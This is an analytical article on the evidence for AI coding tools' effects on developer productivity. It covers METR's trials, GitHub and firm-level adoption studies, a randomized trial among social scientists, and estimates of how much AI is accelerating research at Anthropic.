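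METR is probably right that the trial understates the saving, since the largest biases all lower the estimate, but the true saving could still be smaller than estimated. Developers who have got used to agents might work more slowly without them than they did in early 2025, or put less effort into tasks they resent doing by hand. Either would inflate the estimated saving.

Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot of time, but the first trial showed that such expectations can be far too high. A developer might expect AI to cut a task from 20 hours to two when it would actually cut it to ten. How much the missing tasks matter therefore depends on how well developers' expectations predict actual savings.

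*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested this using METR's public data. Across the whole sample, tasks took 6% less time with AI. Tasks on which developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour took 12% less time, compared with 5% less for the rest. The predictions seem somewhat informative, but a difference of seven points is modest. TFD also chose the one-hour cutoff after trying others, partly because it made the difference larger, and doesn't report how uncertain these figures are.

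The effect of AI also varied by developer. In a model with a separate effect for each person, the developer who gained most took an estimated 25% less time with AI.

TFD then makes a rough guess at what the trial would have found without the refusals and withheld tasks. It assumes that half of all tasks are missing and that AI would have saved seven percentage points more time on those, which raises the average saving from 6% to between 9% and 10%. It also assumes that half of the developers are missing and that they all resemble the one who gained most. The same adjustment for missing tasks raises that developer's saving from 25% to between 28% and 29%. Averaging the two halves gives roughly 20% less time, or 1.25 times the speed.

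The assumption of half is high. METR said that 30% to 50% of developers had withheld some tasks, not that they had withheld 30% to 50% of their tasks, and it thinks the biases affect a minority of developers and tasks. But the calculation can't account for tasks with larger savings than any in the data, which are the ones developers said they were withholding. TFD offers the 20% as an illustration, not a best guess. It suggests that selection could hide a moderate saving if the missing tasks and people resemble the most favorable ones in the trial. The true saving would be very large only if the missing tasks and people had savings of a kind the trial never observed.

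METR has described the result with varying confidence. In its report on the trial, it called it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered the data very weak evidence for how much more. In its progress report for the same month, METR wrote that the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The more cautious description fits the numbers better, because the measured savings alone could be due to chance, and the case for a real gain depends heavily on the direction of the biases and on what developers told METR.

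### Replacing the trial

METR proposed six ways to continue the research, each of which avoids some of the trial's problems:

- Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, could persuade more people to work without AI for a while.
- Randomizing by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, would give them less reason to withhold particular tasks. But it would drive away even more keen users, and the results would be less precise because developers differ so much.
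- Giving everyone a fixed task would stop developers from choosing what to submit. It would also give up the main strength of the original design, which was that people did their own work.
- Records of everyday work, such as commits and transcripts, don't require anyone to stop using AI. METR notes that Claude Code writes about 4% of all commits on GitHub. But such records don't show how long the work would have taken by hand.
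- Carefully worded questionnaires, combined with studies of how people spend their time, might reduce the errors in self-reports.
- Tests of what agents can do alone are relevant to productivity, but they leave out the developer.

METR has since tried several of these approaches, including its study of staff transcripts and its survey of technical workers. Its November 2026 pilot on a fixed task also avoided the refusals by giving everyone an AI model. Because no one worked without AI, the pilot can't update the 19% slowdown or the later savings.

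## From more code to shipped software

METR's trials timed individual tasks, so they can't show whether developers who code faster also ship more software. To find out, Demirer and colleagues used the records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare output before and after each developer started using an AI tool. They measured output at six stages, from lines of code to releases. Lines of code increased enormously, but releases increased much less.

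### Output at six stages

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

| Tool | Lines changed | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete alone | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
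| Interactive agents alone | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents alone | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | – |
| All three, cumulative | 1,630% | 290% | 180% | 150% | 50% | 30% |

The cumulative figures match the sums of the single-tool figures. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents are added, and 180% with all three tools. The often-quoted 741% increase in lines is for interactive agents alone and corresponds to a 20% increase in releases, not 30%.

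The autocomplete estimates come from developers who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, and the agent estimates from developers who started in 2025. No group in the study adopted the three tools one after another, and many of the 2025 group had probably used autocomplete already, so adding the percentages gives only a rough total.

The effects of the two kinds of agent were hard to separate too, because people who adopt an autonomous agent also start using interactive ones much more. Demirer and colleagues credited autonomous agents only with the work in the agents' own pull requests, and credited interactive agents with the rest of the increase. Autonomous agents can't issue releases, so that cell is empty. Their effect on pull requests is about twice as large as their effect on commits.

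The percentages are averages of each developer's own change, which makes them larger than the growth in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The actual gains were also largest among the least active developers. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

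The release estimates rest on far fewer developers than the other estimates. Demirer and colleagues could use only developers who had issued a release in the weeks before adoption, which left 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users. Those users issued 29% more releases after adopting it. For GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex, the estimated gains were about 1% and 0.2%, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Claude Code may be the better tool, but Demirer and colleagues suggest that its users may also have already been more sophisticated programmers.

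Some developers may have adopted AI just as a busy project began. To see how much this could inflate the measured gains, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run the same way on any computer. Docker's adopters were still making 23% more commits months later. Some of that may be a real benefit of Docker, so the figure is a rough upper limit on the bias. Subtracting all of it from the interactive agents' 109% would still leave a large gain in commits. The same bias would matter much more for the 20% gain in releases, although Docker's effects were much smaller than those of the AI tools at every stage.

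Better models seem to explain more of the growth than practice does. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits declined at first, leveled off, and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The early autocomplete users of 2022, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise.

Counting releases could also understate the benefit. Releases rose gradually after adoption, so some of the extra work may not have reached users within 30 weeks. A team that releases monthly will also still issue twelve releases a year, even if each one contains twice as many improvements. But a release full of bugs counts the same as a good one, and Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of quality.

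### More apps, but no more use

App stores show whether anybody wants the extra software. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly figures from four of the largest marketplaces:

- Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 by April 2026.
- New apps on Google Play had been declining for years, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025. They then recovered to about 60,000 by mid-2026.
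- New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, although this growth began before agents became common.
- SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

Total use of the new apps didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat on Apple's and Google's stores and kept falling on Chrome's. If the extra apps had included many small successes, the totals should have risen with the number of apps.

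A larger share of the new apps attracted almost no users. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Building some of these was probably a Cadillac task, one that people take on only because AI has made it quick.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought users little benefit, which goes a bit further than their data. Someone who builds an app for one family or small club may be very happy with nine downloads. Good apps can also go unnoticed because people's attention and the space in the stores' search rankings are limited. Three months is a short time to find an audience, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the problem is the apps' quality or users' difficulty finding them. Their figures also leave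 out software that companies write for their own use.

### Why extra code has a limit

Before a team can release software, someone has to decide what belongs in the release, check that the parts work together and fix whatever breaks. If AI helps the team write much more code but the team has no more time for these tasks, much of the new code will have to wait to be released.

Demirer and colleagues model this as a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means extra code is a very poor substitute for human effort.

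A simple case shows how strong a limit this is. Suppose code and human effort have equal weight in one stage, AI multiplies the code by A, and human effort stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.25, output grows by a factor of

(½ × A^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code reduces A^(−3) to one eighth, so output grows by 21%. An eightfold increase makes A^(−3) almost zero and raises output by 26%, and any further increase in code adds practically nothing to output.

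The table compares this with less severe cases. (For an elasticity ε below 1, the 3 in the formula becomes (1 − ε)/ε.)

| Increase in code | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 21% | 33% | 41% |
| Eightfold | 26% | 78% | 183% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 100% | No limit |

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from autocomplete alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. They started from the 228% increase in lines and found the values that best reproduced the gains at the five later stages. The best fit weights the previous stage's output at about three quarters and human effort at one quarter. Applying the formula five times with these values predicts gains of 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. The measured gains were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

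With the same values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%. Interactive agents raised them by 20%, so under this model they must do more than supply code. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion by looking at the middle stages, where interactive agents did much better than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. An agent that runs the tests and describes its changes also saves effort on commits and pull requests. As agents take on more of the later work, the bottleneck should move closer to the release.

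The estimate of 0.25 is fragile, though. It comes from fitting two parameters to five data points, and it assumes that every stage has the same elasticity and weights. The largest drop in the data is between lines and files, and wordy code would inflate the figure for lines the most. Demirer and colleagues argue that wordiness shouldn't matter because autocomplete users approve each suggestion, but people can approve a wordy suggestion if it works. If some of the 228% gain in lines was padding, less of the real gain disappeared at the first step, and the true elasticity is higher. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and treat the result as suggestive.

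### The queue for review

Public GitHub projects are a poor guide to what happens inside companies, which have managers, deadlines and paying customers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps managers track the work of engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar meetings and entries in Jira, a widely used task-tracking program.

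Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had adopted a tool with firms that hadn't yet. They argue that the timing often depended on how long security checks and legal approval took, which has little to do with how fast a firm was growing. That is plausible, but a firm that approves a new tool quickly may also be changing other things.

| Measure | Assistants | Agents |
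|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | No significant change |

Of the three gains with assistants, only the one in commits was statistically significant. All three were significant with agents.

These data count an issue as resolved once the finished work is in use. The estimated effects on resolved issues were slightly positive but not significant, and those for agents rule out an increase of more than 12%. The number of completed "epics" (whole features or projects) didn't rise significantly either.

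Teams might have started to do more work per issue, a real gain that the count would miss. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a program to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average predicted time didn't change. Their evidence is therefore stronger than a count of releases, which ignores the size of each release.

The coding gains are much smaller than on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton measured the effect of a firm's adoption, and not everyone in a firm uses the tool. This also dilutes any effect on the number of issues resolved. If half of a firm's engineers used agents and each resolved 20% more issues, the firm's total would rise by 10%, an increase the data don't rule out.

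Much of the gain seems to disappear during code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of code for revision. The extra pull requests add to reviewers' work, as does any drop in the quality of the code.

This can cancel a gain, as in a hypothetical team where each pull request takes five hours to write and one hour to review. The team spends 100 hours a week writing and 20 hours reviewing, so it writes and merges 20 pull requests. Agents then cut the writing time to four hours, but the code is less familiar and takes 1.25 hours to review. If the team divides its time as before, it writes 25 pull requests a week, up 25%, but merges only 16, down 20%. The review queue grows by nine pull requests every week.

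The team can do better by moving people from writing to reviewing. Each pull request now takes 5¼ hours in total instead of six, so 120 hours cover almost 23 pull requests, a gain of 14%. So a review bottleneck can be partly an organizational problem. It may shrink as managers notice the queue, but reviewers need to know the project, and a company can't always find more people who do.

Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but their estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and can't exclude a fall of up to 13.8%. Large staff cuts are therefore unlikely to explain why firms resolved the same number of issues, although a moderate reduction in engineers would fit the data.

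Research on the code editor Cursor is more encouraging about review. Sarkar's study of merged pull requests is one of two that Demirer and colleagues cite for productivity gains of 35–40%. A merged pull request has passed review, so a gain of that size suggests that some companies' reviewers kept up, though it doesn't show that the merged changes were as good as before. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term. A project could therefore later lose some of the time it gained at first.

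### A randomized trial with the same pattern

Neither Demirer and colleagues nor Chen and Stratton could assign the tools at random. A trial among social scientists did assign them at random, and it also found that people with the tools started more work but didn't finish more. Quantitative social scientists write code to clean data and run statistical tests, but their final output is a paper.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes the trial, which began in March 2026. The researchers recruited social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code. They then surveyed them and a control group over six months. People with access started 14% more empirical projects but didn't submit or post significantly more papers. Their work also didn't score any better on quality, according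 to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026).

The trial also shows why it is risky to judge a tool by the results of people who choose to use it. Of the 1,208 social scientists recruited, 248 were already using coding agents. These early adopters produced more research than the others, and an AI grader gave their work higher marks. Randomly assigned access produced no such difference in papers or quality, so the more productive researchers were probably quicker to try new tools. Demirer and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this mistake because they compare each developer's output with that developer's earlier output.

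Six months is too short to settle whether the extra projects will become papers. Many empirical papers take years, and some of the new projects may be unfinished. Access to Claude Code also increased AI use only modestly. In the group with access, 42% used AI for data analysis and 34% for data cleaning, compared with 35% and 25% of the control group. With such a small difference in use, the trial could miss even a substantial benefit for those who changed how they worked.

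In *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*, a Korean news report on the trial, 송 (2026) identifies getting data and writing as the bottlenecks. They limit research output much as review limits software output. A researcher who can run an analysis in an afternoon still has to wait for access to the tax records it needs.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

All this evidence suggests that a large increase in code brings a small increase in finished work. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa reached a much more optimistic conclusion about one unusual company.

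Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude writes much of it, and the engineers direct and review the work. The company calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa asked how much more research such an increase implies. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. It also assumes an elasticity of 1 between code and other work. Research output then grows by a factor of

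8^½ = 2.83

Surprisingly, Kwa's argument gives nearly the same answer for other elasticities. The calculation starts from the amount of code that people chose to produce. If code were a poor substitute for other work, researchers would spend less time on it as AI made it faster, and use the freed time for the work that was holding them up. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they would have to code more than eight times as fast. If code were a good substitute, they would spend more time on it, so a smaller speed-up would be enough.

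| Elasticity | Speed-up needed in coding | Share of time spent coding | Growth in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The same reasoning sets a lower limit on the elasticity. Kwa thinks it reasonable to believe that AI makes Anthropic's staff less than 23 times as fast at writing code, and that they still spend more than 17% of their time coding. If so, the elasticity must be at least 0.5.

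Kwa then considers why the true gain might be smaller. AI may speed up routine code much more than important code. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, and Kwa settles on about 2.5. The gain would be smaller still if AI code is longer than human code written for the same purpose. METR's early-2025 trial gives a very uncertain estimate of this difference, with a midpoint of 1.83 times as long. At that ratio, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4 and the gain in research falls to about twofold.

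Kwa doubts that padding explains most of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the older ones. But people may still be producing more code that they barely need, as Kwa has seen at METR.

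These are Kwa's own views, and others at METR disagree with them. The weakest step is the assumption that researchers divide their time sensibly. Without it, a large volume of code doesn't show that the code was worth writing. People can misjudge how to spend their time, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they kept using AI even though it slowed them down.

The GitHub data give a further reason for doubt. After adopting interactive agents, developers changed 8.4 times as many lines, almost the same increase as at Anthropic. Kwa's simplest formula would convert that to 2.9 times the output, but pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%.

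The comparison isn't quite fair to Kwa, because Anthropic counts only merged code, and the GitHub average gives as much weight to an occasional hobbyist as to a full-time engineer. A release is also a crude measure of value. Still, the GitHub figures show that lines of code can increase eightfold while finished work increases much less.

### Two elasticities that measure different things

Kwa's elasticity of at least 0.5 seems to contradict the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, partly because the two numbers describe different pairs of inputs. The 0.25 describes how well more pull requests make up for a lack of human effort at a single stage, such as turning pull requests into a project. Kwa's number describes how well code makes up for everything else in a researcher's whole job, including thinking, writing and running experiments.

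Whether people can move their time between tasks affects the results much more. Demirer and colleagues hold human effort fixed at the later stages, so there is soon nobody to handle extra code. Kwa lets researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. Likewise, the invented team with the review queue lost 20% of its output when it kept its old timetable but gained 14% when it rearranged its hours.

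With the lower elasticity of 0.25, Kwa's model predicts that eight times as much code would still increase research output about 2.5-fold, compared with only 26% if effort on other work is fixed. For the 2.5-fold increase, researchers would have to code about 270 times as fast and spend only 1.5% of their time coding. Kwa would reject those numbers as absurd, which is why the model points to a higher elasticity.

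The two estimates also use different evidence. Demirer and colleagues inferred from the small rise in final output that code is a poor substitute for human effort. Kwa had no measure of the research itself, and inferred that code must be fairly useful to people from how much of it they produced. If many of the extra lines are padding or barely useful, Kwa's lower limit of 0.5 no longer holds.

Assuming fixed effort is probably too pessimistic for a small group of researchers who can change their plans in a day. It may be more accurate for a company where only a few people can approve changes, or for a volunteer project whose maintainer has two free evenings a week. Demirer and colleagues call the assumption a significant simplification, because developers rearrange their work in practice.

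### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

A better test of Kwa's estimate would measure how fast Anthropic's research is progressing, not how much code it produces. METR tried to do this between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free access to its models.

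METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

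Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis is done, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny reports that one possible reason is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make recent progress look faster than it was.

Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone has made progress roughly 1.8 times as fast.

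That is close to what Kwa's reasoning predicts. AI research needs computing power as well as people, so making the people 2.83 times as productive doesn't make research 2.83 times as fast. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research grows with the 0.55 power of the speed-up in labor, and gets an overall gain of 1.77 times. The match only weakly supports Kwa's reasoning, because METR's range includes values that fit a much smaller productivity gain, its figure is for a later period with better models, and nobody knows how much extra research it takes to double the pace of a benchmark index.

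The estimate surprised some of the people who follow this most closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic had said in April that its acceleration was well short of a doubling, and by September it estimated a factor of at least 1.5.

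Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold anything that could help competitors move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but it adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

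If METR is right, Anthropic has turned more of its extra code into results than the firms in Chen and Stratton's data did. This may be partly because its staff can use stronger models before anyone else, and because a research group can learn from an experiment without preparing a release for customers. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on benchmarks is easier to speed up than work without clear answers.

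METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is the assessment's most important finding for comparing Anthropic with ordinary software companies. It is also one of the hardest to evaluate because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.
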